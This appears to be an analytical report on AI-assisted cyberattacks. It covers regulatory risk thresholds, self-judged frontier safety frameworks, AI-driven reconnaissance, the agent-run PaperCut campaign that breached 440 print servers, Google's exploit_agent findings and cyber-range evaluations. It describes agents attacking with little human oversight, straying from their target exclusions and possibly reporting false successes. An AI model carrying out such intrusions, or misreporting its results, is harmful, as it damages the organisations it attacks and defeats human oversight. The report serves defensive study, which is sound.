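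SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is narrower. It concerns catastrophic risks, in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One clause covers such harm from a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The clause would not apply if a criminal closely directed the model through the same attack. Many of the operations that Anthropic reported, in which people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, might therefore fall outside it even if they had been far more destructive.

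California's damage threshold of $1 billion is much lower than OpenAI's. An attack that did $100,000 of damage per firm would pass California's threshold after 10,000 firms and OpenAI's after two million. But the law requires a single incident, and it isn't obvious whether 10,000 break-ins through one flaw would count as one incident. A worm released once would fit the wording more easily than an agent that attacks each firm separately over several months.

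The EU code asks developers to define their own levels of risk, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds. Neither contains a technical test for when a model becomes dangerous. SB 53 also lets California seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its published framework.

### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI wrote the threshold for Astra, ran most of the published tests, interpreted the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI's leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. Google DeepMind also leaves these decisions to internal bodies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, is favorable to the latest version overall but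 criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to interpret its threshold narrowly or judge its safeguards generously, and it can also change the framework that sets the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release. That is a good reason to revise the framework, but a threshold only weakly constrains a company that can change it when a model reaches it.

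*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, pointed out that when OpenAI published the 2025 framework, it had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. It had to do this while Astra was in development. The framework called for a halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only some work and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The requirements it published on 1 September were qualitative. Safeguards had to prevent misuse robustly and to detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model rapidly. OpenAI gave no threshold that an outsider could use to check the decision.

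In OpenAI's favour, it gave its own product its highest rating and made real sacrifices. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and it held back its largest training run. Holding back that run is hard to reconcile with a marketing motive, although a frightening rating could help a company advertise how powerful its model is.

Companies can reply that outsiders now test some models. Such tests can produce evidence that complicates a developer's own rating. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes Irregular's finding that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded, which seems to weaken the case for the Critical rating. But Irregular, which sells such tests, only measured what the model could do, and OpenAI decided what followed from the results. AISI, a public body, has said that its own tests support the rating.

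OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. This would help with the conflict of interest. Public testers would also need a more exact threshold than the current ones, one that states which systems count as hardened and how many a model must break into to cross it.

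## What does AI add to reconnaissance?

None of the four developers' thresholds mentions reconnaissance, although most intrusions begin with it. Reconnaissance covers three tasks: finding exposed systems across the internet, researching one organisation and its people, and mapping a network from the inside. Ordinary programs already did part of each task cheaply, and people did the rest.

| Task | Already cheap | Needed a person's judgement |
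|---|---|---|
| Finding exposed systems | Contacting millions of addresses and recording the replies | Recognising unusual systems and choosing which to attack |
| Researching an organisation | Searching websites, job adverts and social media | Working out who matters and what story they would believe |
| Mapping a network from inside | Listing the machines and accounts within reach | Working out which of them lead to valuable data, without being noticed |

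### Finding exposed systems

Counting machines on the internet is routine, and attackers search for targets in much the same way, so neither job needs an AI model. In October 2025, the technology company F5 disclosed that a state-backed intruder had stolen source code for its BIG-IP products. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that over 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP systems were exposed to the internet. Trend Micro (2026), another security company, found that an Iran-aligned group was scanning for a flaw within days of its disclosure.

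The work that follows is slower, because somebody has to work out which of the 600,000 hosts are worth attacking, what else they run and which known flaws apply. Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave this work to an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent found targets and their vulnerabilities, obtained exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* quotes a Unit 42 director as saying AI had let the hacker "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaigns. But the confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand, so in this case AI helped more with finding targets than with breaking into them.

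### Researching an organisation and its people

To trick a clerk at Harrow Freight, an attacker might want to know who approves invoices, which suppliers the firm uses and how its managers write. Much of this is public, but it takes a person hours to collect and understand, and longer in a foreign language.

Google's threat intelligence group watches for attackers who use the company's Gemini models. Its February report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes how hackers linked to North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used AI in the last quarter of 2025. The group concluded that models let the hackers move from research to active targeting faster and on a broader scale.

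An Iranian group looked up official email addresses and researched potential business partners of its targets to find a believable reason for getting in touch. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters collected information on defence and cybersecurity companies, including technical job roles and salaries. A China-based group compiled details on individuals, some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries.

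The clearest link between AI-assisted reconnaissance and an attack involves a group that Google hasn't tied to any country. The group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The link is weaker for the China-based group. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of that group's research, but it did see the group later target similar people in Pakistan.

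Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind this activity, and said it had not seen state-backed groups gain any breakthrough ability. AI plausibly sped up the groups' research, since models summarise and translate quickly, but Google gave no figure for the time saved.

The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers had begun asking for more detail. Some had models map the hierarchy of finance, security and personnel departments at large companies and identify those companies' outside partners. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of an important target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it.

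### Mapping a network from inside

An intruder new to a network can usually list nearby machines with ordinary software. The SolarWinds malware surveyed its surroundings automatically, but people chose which victims to pursue. Inside Harrow, the hard part would be realising that a badly named server holds the customer contracts and that the technician's account can reach it.

Fewer public cases cover this task, partly because only the victim or the model's developer is likely to see it happen. Google observed a suspected China-linked group that used Gemini for initial research on its targets and later asked it for help with lateral movement. People still did the work, and the model advised them. In July 2026, Trend Micro reported that one AI agent had carried out reconnaissance and lateral movement inside a target's network on its own.

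### From research assistant to agent

Claude did much of the reconnaissance in GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. In February, Google had seen attackers' interest in agents grow but had no evidence that they were using the autonomous agents available at the time in real operations, so its view was incomplete.

Google's findings soon changed. In May, it reported that a suspected China-linked attacker had used open-source agent frameworks, which anyone can download, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents explored the targets' systems and checked for vulnerabilities with little human oversight. Google did not report a breach at either organisation.

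According to a summary of Google's third-quarter findings by the news site CyberInsider, criminals and state-backed hackers were moving from using AI as a research or coding assistant to building agents that scanned targets, dealt with failures and collected credentials by themselves. By 30 October, Google was advising defenders, in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on highly automated intrusions that used such agent frameworks.

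The list of targets grew in November. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google had seen open-source frameworks used in activity against a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. The same findings include the Russian-speaking hackers' exploit_agent system, which also automated the break-in. Otto writes only that the activity was "targeting" the aerospace organisation, which does not mean that anyone got in. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, calls it an intrusion.

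Four days before Google's report, Unit 42 published an analysis of attackers who used one of the same frameworks to autonomously breach semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations. This is stronger evidence that such probing can lead to a breach. The two companies may have seen some of the same attacks, so adding their cases together could count some attacks twice.

All these reports have the same gap. They describe attacks that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often an agent's reconnaissance leads nowhere.

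### The attacks on Japan

The most detailed account of agents probing many organisations is a Japanese study by the security company Trend Micro, *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) ("Not only ARTEX"). Published on 23 October 2026, it examines three sets of servers that attackers had used and left exposed. The servers still held target lists, results and logs, so the researchers could see how much of the work AI had done in each case. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings.

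| | AI's role | Period in 2026 | Known targets and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 44 agents ran the whole process | A short period in October | Checks for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan |
| Second case | Helped a human attacker plan and build tools | 24 days in August and September | Theft of land and commercial records, credentials and email data from one server |
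| Third case | Only helped write tools and scripts | At least six campaigns, January to October | Attempts on network equipment and servers, with organisations in Europe, Qatar and Colombia on the search lists |

In the first case, the agents produced an index of evidence and a report in the same format for every organisation. A human team could do this too, but the paperwork takes time, and the operator got at least 19 sets in a short period. The 19 organisations were not necessarily victims of theft, because checking that a weakness is real comes before using it to steal something. The operator had also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

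The clearest theft was in the second case, where a person led the attack. The stolen data was on a mapping server that still had its default password, so getting in took little skill. The researchers concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". They found no evidence that the three cases shared an operator.

ARTEX, the framework in the study's title, is linked to separate attacks. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that investigators found it on servers used against Japanese companies and identified eight firms that had disclosed breaches. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a wider investigation found around 1,000 suspected attack servers between October and mid-November. Most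 hosted AI tools that search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. The figure counts attackers' machines, so it doesn't directly measure how many organisations they entered.

### A test on 300 servers

A controlled test can show how often models succeed, which real cases can't. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (June 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues from Fudan University and other institutions in China had 19 models attack 300 servers they had built for the study.

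The test used 30 known vulnerabilities, disclosed between 2015 and 2025, that let an attacker run commands on a machine. Each vulnerability was tested on ten servers, five running the vulnerable program alongside one secure program and five running it alongside three secure ones. The agent got general-purpose security tools, the server's address and the goal of taking control, but no web access and no information about what the server ran. Each model had three attempts at each server, with limits such as 40 minutes or 40 steps per attempt, and needed to succeed only once.

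Earlier tests often skipped reconnaissance by telling the model which program to attack, and sometimes even its version or a way in. An agent given only an address has to discover what is running, work out which program is vulnerable and ignore the others. If it never finds the vulnerable program, it will fail even if it knows how to exploit the flaw.

| Model | Two programs per server | Four programs per server |
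|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight, lowest score) | 12.0% | 10.7% |

The best model took control of 207 of the 300 servers. Adding two more secure programs lowered average success across the 19 models only from about 39% to 36%. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark also did better at taking over servers, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of server. This suggests that attackers benefit from general progress in AI even when developers don't train models for hacking.

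Gemini 3 Pro also exploited a flaw disclosed after its training data ended. It identified the program on the server, searched its tools for a matching exploit and found one. Good reconnaissance can therefore make up for a model's lack of knowledge about a flaw if someone has already written the exploit.

Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of the failures to inadequate tools and 42% to models using the tools badly. Both groups include reconnaissance errors. Some models searched too narrowly, missed the vulnerable program and spent their time attacking a secure one. In another case, the tools identified only the general type of website, and the agent kept guessing which application the site ran until time ran out.

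Because the study scores only the final result, it can't give a separate success rate for reconnaissance. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026), another paper from June, proposes first testing whether an agent can identify the vulnerability, then giving it the correct answer and testing whether it can exploit that vulnerability. An agent that fails the first step can therefore still be tested on the second.

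The 300 servers were also easier than most real targets. Each had a serious known flaw, none had more than four programs, and no defender was watching. The agents didn't have to choose a victim, research its staff or map a network from inside, so the test covers only a small part of reconnaissance. But the newest of the 19 models dates from December 2025, and current models are considerably stronger.

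### Is reconnaissance dangerous in itself?

Much reconnaissance is ordinary activity. Reading a company's website and job adverts is generally lawful, but the rules on scanning other people's computers vary between countries. Defenders scan their own networks every day, and researchers scan the internet to warn the owners of vulnerable machines. Blocking all requests to AI models for help with reconnaissance would deprive defenders and researchers of a useful tool.

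Malicious and legitimate requests can also look identical. A real recruiter asks about job roles and salaries, as the North Korean group did, and Google says this case blurs the line between professional research and malicious reconnaissance. In another case, a Chinese group posed as a security researcher while it had Gemini analyse test results against specific US targets. The difference is often who is asking and whether the target has given permission, which a model usually can't check.

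Reconnaissance can multiply the harm done by the later stages of an attack. Suppose a gang has a working exploit for one login product and can make only 500 attempts. If one company in a hundred runs a vulnerable version and the gang picks companies at random, it gets into about five. If reconnaissance gives it a list on which half the companies are vulnerable, the same exploit gets it into about 250. But such a list is useless without a working exploit, stolen password or successful deception.

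For a common product that reports its version, a scanner without AI can produce a better list of targets. AI adds more when the systems are unusual, or when the attacker wants to approach particular people or needs to understand a network from inside. It also removes the wait between finding a weakness and testing it, since the same agent can do both.

Research on people is the main kind of reconnaissance that can cause harm without a later cyberattack. A state that compiles files on members of a separatist organisation, for example, may use them for surveillance or arrests. The danger of technical reconnaissance depends much more on what the attacker can do next, so a model that maps thousands of networks is a greater risk when it or its user can also exploit what it finds.

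## Can AI attack hundreds of organisations at once?

Over about two days, from 31 August to 2 September 2026, an attacker using AI agents broke into at least 440 print servers. The servers belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and to others that investigators couldn't name. AI can therefore help an attacker enter hundreds of organisations almost at once, at least when they all run the same vulnerable software. Taking control of an organisation's whole network was much harder, and the attacker did so at only 12 organisations.

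### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools, companies and public bodies use to manage and charge for printing. Many customers run it on their own servers, where it usually has extensive rights over the machine and a connection to the rest of the network. An intruder on the print server may therefore be able to reach the organisation's other systems.

On Thursday 27 August, the company published an advisory and emergency patches for two zero-day flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Together, they let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. Once the patches were out, anyone could compare the old and new versions of the software and work out what the flaws were.

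The fullest account of what followed comes from GreyNoise, a security company that runs a network of sensors to attract and study attackers. It had been watching one of this attacker's servers since early July because somebody was using it to attack several other companies' products. GreyNoise believes the attacker speaks Russian.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
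| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the advisory and both versions of the software |
| 15:54 | The attacker develops exploits and tests them on servers in Africa |
| 16:09 | A newly built tool identifies 462 potentially vulnerable targets |
| 16:26 | The target list reaches 1,005 addresses |
| 18:39 | The attacker enters the first real victim, in Australia |
| 21:00 | The attacker confirms domain administrator access there |
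| 1 September, 08:30 | The agents begin the main campaign |
| 23:12 | The last entry of the day brings the total to more than 223 systems |
| 2 September, 15:45 | The last entry of the day brings the total to 440 |

The attacker compromised the first victim 3 hours and 55 minutes after starting with an empty workspace. In that time, the attacker also built a small private practice network with eight invented users.

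The main campaign began on Tuesday morning, less than five days after the advisory. Hundreds of agents, running an open-weight DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex harness, entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and began collecting credentials within a minute. They had entered 78 by the end of the first hour.

The campaign's later pace is a better guide to how fast it could continue than the 26-second figure. That figure works out at one organisation every 2.4 seconds, or about 1,500 an hour. After the 78 in the first hour, the agents averaged only about 11 an hour for the rest of the day. The attacker had prepared the targets in advance and started hundreds of sessions together, so the agents probably broke into the easiest servers in the opening burst.

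### From 440 servers to 12 networks

GreyNoise counted how far the attacker got with each victim.

| Outcome | Number | Share of the 440 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the print server | 440 | 100% | |
| Took credentials | 280 | 64% | 64% |
| Took system or domain secrets | 147 | 33% | 53% |
| Gained domain administrator | 12 | 2.7% | 8% |

The last column is based on the assumption that every victim in one row is also in the row above, which is likely but not certain. System and domain secrets are stored keys and password data that may give an attacker access to other machines.

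The number of successful attacks falls most steeply at the last step, moving from the print server to the rest of the network. All 440 servers ran the same product with the same two flaws, so one exploit could work on most of them. The route into the rest of the network, however, depended on how each victim had set up its systems. Agents should differ from worms in their ability to adapt to each victim, but here that adaptation produced only 12 complete takeovers.

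That number may understate what the agents could do, because the attacker left some victims alone for days after breaking in, which GreyNoise attributes to the attacker's inaction. When the attacker gained domain administrator access, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, including 7 minutes at one American high school. With more effort, the attacker might have gained the same access at some of the other 428 victims.

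Two other facts suggest that many of them were difficult. Eight of the takeovers were among the 78 organisations entered in the first hour (about 10%), and at most four were among the other 360 or so (about 1%). *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation by another security company, Blackpoint Cyber, also reports that on 3 September the attacker still had 398 candidates on an active list, 367 of them marked as failed or incomplete, so the attacker had not simply forgotten them.

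GreyNoise's figures don't agree on one detail. Its timeline places the first domain administrator access in Australia, but its country totals show none there.

At each of the 12 organisations, the attacker copied the credentials for the entire network. Seven of the 12 were in education, as were 204 of the 440 victims overall. The other victims included nine in government and eight in health and social care. GreyNoise attributes the high share in education mainly to who buys PaperCut, and considers the campaign opportunistic.

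GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to hand the access to other criminals or use it for theft or ransomware, so the known harm is unauthorised access and stolen credentials. That is serious for a school, but less severe than the harm from WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England.

### Victims the attacker meant to spare

The attacker kept a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China, Iran and much of the former Soviet Union. The list came from earlier campaigns, and nobody has established the reason for it. GreyNoise still counted 20 compromised systems in eight of those countries: nine in South Africa, five in Brazil, and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. One of the 12 complete takeovers was in South Africa. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) also names Russia, but GreyNoise's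 country totals include no Russian victim.

GreyNoise calls this "Agents Gone Wild" but says it is uncertain why the agents strayed. They may not have disobeyed their instructions. The attacker used a free database to match internet addresses to countries, and such databases contain errors. The list of excluded countries also changed during the campaign. Blackpoint Cyber found a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe off new target lists, and those four countries account for 16 of the 20 victims. All four were already on the exclusion list that GreyNoise dates to the evening of 31 August, so perhaps the exclusions hadn't been applied to every batch of targets.

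About one in 22 victims was in a place the attacker had decided not to attack. A person who breaks into companies one at a time would have more chances to notice this kind of mistake.

### How much did people still direct?

GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber seem to disagree about how autonomous the PaperCut campaign was. In SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, GreyNoise says the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint Cyber says the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation".

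Both can be right, because GreyNoise counts tasks and Blackpoint Cyber asks who made the decisions. Suppose an agent completes 500 small tasks and a person makes five choices: which product to attack, what to take, which countries to avoid, when to start and when to stop. The agent has done 99% of the tasks in an attack that the person directed.

The records contain several signs that a person was involved. Eighty minutes after the work began, the software prompted the attacker for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber found notes, apparently written by an AI assistant, that mentioned material the user had requested and a scan the user had interrupted. Nothing it recovered showed a model finding a zero-day, choosing hundreds of targets and breaking into them without human involvement.

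Blackpoint Cyber also separates the AI's work from that of ordinary programs. A fixed program did the repetitive work. It could handle 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. AI appears to have helped with the research, written and corrected the programs, worked out why attempts had failed, and kept notes so that later sessions could continue where earlier ones had stopped.

Those notes show how much went wrong. On 1 September, the attacker fed 517 targets into the first full run. A file from the same day sorts 291 failures by cause:

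- 161 servers never returned the result the attacker expected.
- 60 ran the attacker's code but failed at the next step.
- 56 rejected a change to their settings.
- 12 timed out.
- 2 failed for other reasons.

If both figures describe the same run, it succeeded against 226 targets, close to the 223 or more that GreyNoise counted by the end of that day. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two companies could have defined success differently.

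Sorting failures like this is tedious, skilled work, and it helps when the attacker can correct the cause and try again. After one correction, the program gained eight more targets. A conventional worm would have kept failing on those eight until its author investigated.

The fixed program probably contributed more to the opening burst than any reasoning by a model did. A prepared exploit can hit many servers in seconds without AI, and WannaCry spread much further than the PaperCut campaign. AI seems to have reduced the labour of turning a new advisory into a working campaign and keeping it going, but it didn't make the PaperCut campaign bigger than earlier mass attacks.

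Nobody knows how long this attacker would have taken without AI. Writing the exploit may not have been very difficult. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers using language models produced working exploits for the same flaws within a day of disclosure. The attacker also switched to a publicly available exploit when their own was unreliable. The labour saved on testing, sorting and repair may therefore have mattered more than the labour saved on writing the exploit.

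### The 2023 attacks on the same product

Criminals had attacked PaperCut servers three years earlier through a different flaw. *Malicious Actors Exploit CVE-2023-27350 in PaperCut MF and NG* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, records that PaperCut released a patch in March 2023 and that attackers were exploiting the flaw by mid-April. In early May, a ransomware gang entered the networks of schools and other educational organisations, in some cases stealing data and encrypting systems.

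The 2023 attackers therefore began at least two weeks after the patch, while the AI-assisted attacker of 2026 began after four days. AI may not explain the difference, because the comparison is loose in several ways.

The 2023 and 2026 attacks exploited different flaws, and one may have been easier to reconstruct from its patch than the other. In 2026, attackers were exploiting the flaws before any patch existed, so anyone who read the advisory knew that an attack was possible and worth attempting. The attackers were also different. SecurityWeek reports that those in 2023 included the operator of the Cl0p ransomware and Iranian state-sponsored groups, whose aims and methods had little in common. The US advisory also gives no total number of victims to compare with GreyNoise's 440.

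The 2023 attacks show that intruders who get into a PaperCut server can go on to deploy ransomware, though the advisory does not mention AI. The 2026 attacker had the same kind of access and may still use it or sell it.

The number of vulnerable servers also limits how many organisations an attacker can enter. The security company Rapid7 (2023) counted fewer than 2,000 vulnerable PaperCut servers on the open internet in April 2023. If the number was similar in 2026, the attacker entered more than a fifth of them, and ten times as many agents could not have found ten times as many victims. A flaw in more common software would allow many more victims.

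### Google's reports, May to November

Google's threat intelligence group described three other cases in 2026 that are relevant to mass exploitation. They differ in how much the AI did and how strong the evidence is.

In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Several well-known cybercriminals had planned together to use it on a large scale. The exploit used a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, which let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login. Google alerted the developers, who patched the flaw. Google said its intervention "may have prevented" the attack.

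The attackers would still have needed a valid username and password for every victim. Criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk, so a mass campaign was possible, but an attack using this flaw couldn't have spread by itself as WannaCry did.

Google's report expressed "high confidence" that AI had supported both the discovery of the flaw and the development of the exploit. Google based this on the exploit's code, which had the style of a textbook, with long explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that AI wrote the code but much weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could find a flaw and then ask a model to write the exploit. Despite the report's confidence, CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* says that Google had not yet determined whether AI discovered the flaw.

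Google did explain why AI could plausibly have found the flaw. The developer had written a mistaken exception into the login rules. Conventional testing tools look mainly for crashes and mishandled data, and tend to miss code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. A language model can compare what the developer apparently intended with what the code allows.

The same report describes how the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known vulnerabilities (n-days) and check exploits for them. Google thinks this gave the group a larger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. A large stock is useful for mass exploitation because an attacker can pick whichever exploit fits the servers that reconnaissance has found.

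Google's *From Prompting to Autonomy*, published in September, describes the second case. An attacker, probably seeking money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems between April and June. From there, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign to steal credentials from others, all in under six hours. AI agents did the scanning and fixed their own errors. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, they took thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

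According to CyberInsider, Google considered the campaign's speed and independence important but found nothing new in its techniques. The number of credentials doesn't show how many organisations they came from, because one careless company can leak hundreds. The campaign is strong evidence that an attacker can set up a large operation in an afternoon, but weaker evidence about how many organisations such an operation can enter.

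The third case is exploit_agent, which Google disclosed on 16 November in *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Investigators found the system on a server that its operators had left exposed. It was connected to several models, some frontier models and others running on the operators' own machines. It continuously compared popular web software before and after each patch, inferred what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Stolen data on the same server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as victims.

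Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end with no human in the loop, according to Otto. People still built the system, connected the models and paid for them or stole access to them. A comment in Russian told the user where to enter the access keys. "No human in the loop" therefore means nobody had to approve each attack. The AI still had more autonomy than in the PaperCut campaign, where the attacker interrupted the work to give new instructions.

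It is less clear how well exploit_agent worked. Neither Otto nor Riley says how many victims it had, and some of the stolen data may have come from separate password-guessing programs on the same server. The PaperCut campaign has much better evidence of scale than exploit_agent, but weaker evidence of autonomy. No public case yet shows an AI attacking hundreds of confirmed victims without human direction.

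The November finding seems to contradict Google's September statement only if that statement covered all fully autonomous attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes it that way, reporting that Google had seen no such attacks. CyberInsider describes it more narrowly, as being about systems that find and exploit zero-days. The narrower version is consistent with exploit_agent, which works from patches and so attacks n-days.

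Google expects attackers to find this efficient. A patch shows roughly where the flaw is, so a model has a limited amount of code to study, whereas a search for zero-days may have to cover the whole program.

### What an attacker's server can prove

Much of the best evidence comes from servers that attackers left open by mistake. Blackpoint Cyber found the PaperCut files this way after stopping an attack on a PaperCut server and tracing it to its source. Google found another exposed server, which held a system for organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

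Such a server can hold evidence that a victim never sees. The victim's records show the commands that arrived, but usually not whether a person or a model chose them. Without the attacker's own files, nobody outside the operation would know that 291 of the PaperCut attempts failed, or why.

The files are weaker evidence of who made each decision. Blackpoint Cyber could not identify the model behind every change to the code, and it inferred the AI's role partly from the style of the notes and how the work progressed.

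Finding an AI tool on a server doesn't prove that the attacker used it in the attack. When Unit 42 examined the records of the Chinese-speaking hacker who had given work to a DeepSeek agent, it also found Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The tool's history held only ten entries, all connection tests, checks on the model or a request to install something. A less careful investigator could have reported that Claude had carried out the attack.

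Attackers' own records of success can be wrong too. At one point, the PaperCut program marked attempts as successful before connecting to the victim. The error was found during the campaign and fixed in a later version. Other attackers may not notice such errors, and agents may report successes that never happened, so a victim count is more reliable when investigators can check it with the victims. GreyNoise worked with incident response companies to notify victims, which should expose some false entries. However, GreyNoise hasn't published how many organisations confirmed a break-in.

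GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber also studied the same attacker's infrastructure. Their agreement makes it less likely that either misread the files, but their evidence is not independent.

Finally, attackers who leave their servers open are probably more careless than average. A more disciplined group might use AI better and leave nothing to find, or might avoid unattended agents because they are so easy to detect. Evidence from exposed servers can't show which is more common.

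### Zero-day counts and broken exploits

If AI were making attackers much better at finding flaws, the number of zero-days in use should rise, and it has. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of 8 per month in 2025.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain August's 22 zero-days. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady 11 a month, the probability of 22 or more in a given month would be about 0.2%. But zero-days often come in groups, because an attacker may need two or three flaws to get in. The two PaperCut flaws, for example, may account for two of August's 22. This grouping makes extreme months more common than the calculation suggests, and a single month is too little data to establish a trend.

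The larger problem is that the count includes every exploited zero-day, no matter who found it or how. AI could raise the count by helping attackers find flaws. It could also do so by helping defenders notice attacks they would once have missed, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The count would also rise if spies and criminals simply bought or used more zero-days.

Early exploitation was already common in 2025. GreyNoise cites research by VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, which found that about 29% of the flaws known to have been exploited that year were exploited on or before the day they were published. IANS, a security advisory firm, points out in *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) that attackers have long used automation to study patches and write exploits. It thinks AI is shortening this work rather than changing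 its nature.

The rise is consistent with better models, and AI probably contributed to it, but the totals can't show how much. The share of zero-day exploits with signs of AI involvement, tracked over several years, would be more useful, though it would miss attackers who remove those signs from their code.

Counting published exploits would be even more misleading. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting them all would have greatly overstated the danger.

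Defenders still lose time to exploits that don't work, but these waste much less of an attacker's time if testing is automatic. The PaperCut attacker could try exploits on a private copy of the software and discard those that failed. Even if only one exploit in a hundred works, an attacker with such a test can probably find a working one by generating a few hundred. Exploit_agent ran its drafts automatically, which saves effort, but Google says that unrestricted attacks of this kind leave conspicuous traces and are easier to detect.

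## How far do models get through a simulated network on their own?

The PaperCut attacker entered 440 print servers but took over only 12 networks, so most of the difficulty came after entry. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, let researchers study what happens after entry and repeat the attack under the same conditions. At the start of 2026, no model had completed a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network built by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had broken through a better-protected simulated network in every run they completed.

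### How a range test works

Testers would turn Harrow Freight into a range by building copies of its servers, office computers and user accounts, with flaws that lead from one machine to the next. They would connect an agent to the network, give it a goal such as taking over the domain administrator's account, and let it work without advice. AISI describes its ranges as networks built by experts, with a chain of vulnerabilities that starts after the attacker has gained some access. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could break in from the internet.

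Testers divide the attack into steps, such as finding a password or reaching a new machine, and count how many the model completes. This distinguishes a model that stops at step 3 from one that stops at step 31, even though neither finishes the attack. Testers also limit how much computation each attempt may use, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

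Experts also estimate roughly how long a skilled person would need for the same attack. AISI has published two estimates for its 32-step range, 14 hours and 20 hours.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved from capture-the-flag challenges to cyber ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges but finished the 32-step range attack in only 30% of its attempts.

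### Why long chains fail

As in the earlier twenty-step example, the chances of passing each step multiply. If the steps are independent, an agent that has a 95% chance of passing each one and can't recover from a failure will finish a 32-step attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If it notices and repairs a share r of its failed steps, its chance of getting past each step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × r.

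| Share of failures repaired | Effective success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 19% |
| Half | 97.5% | 44% |
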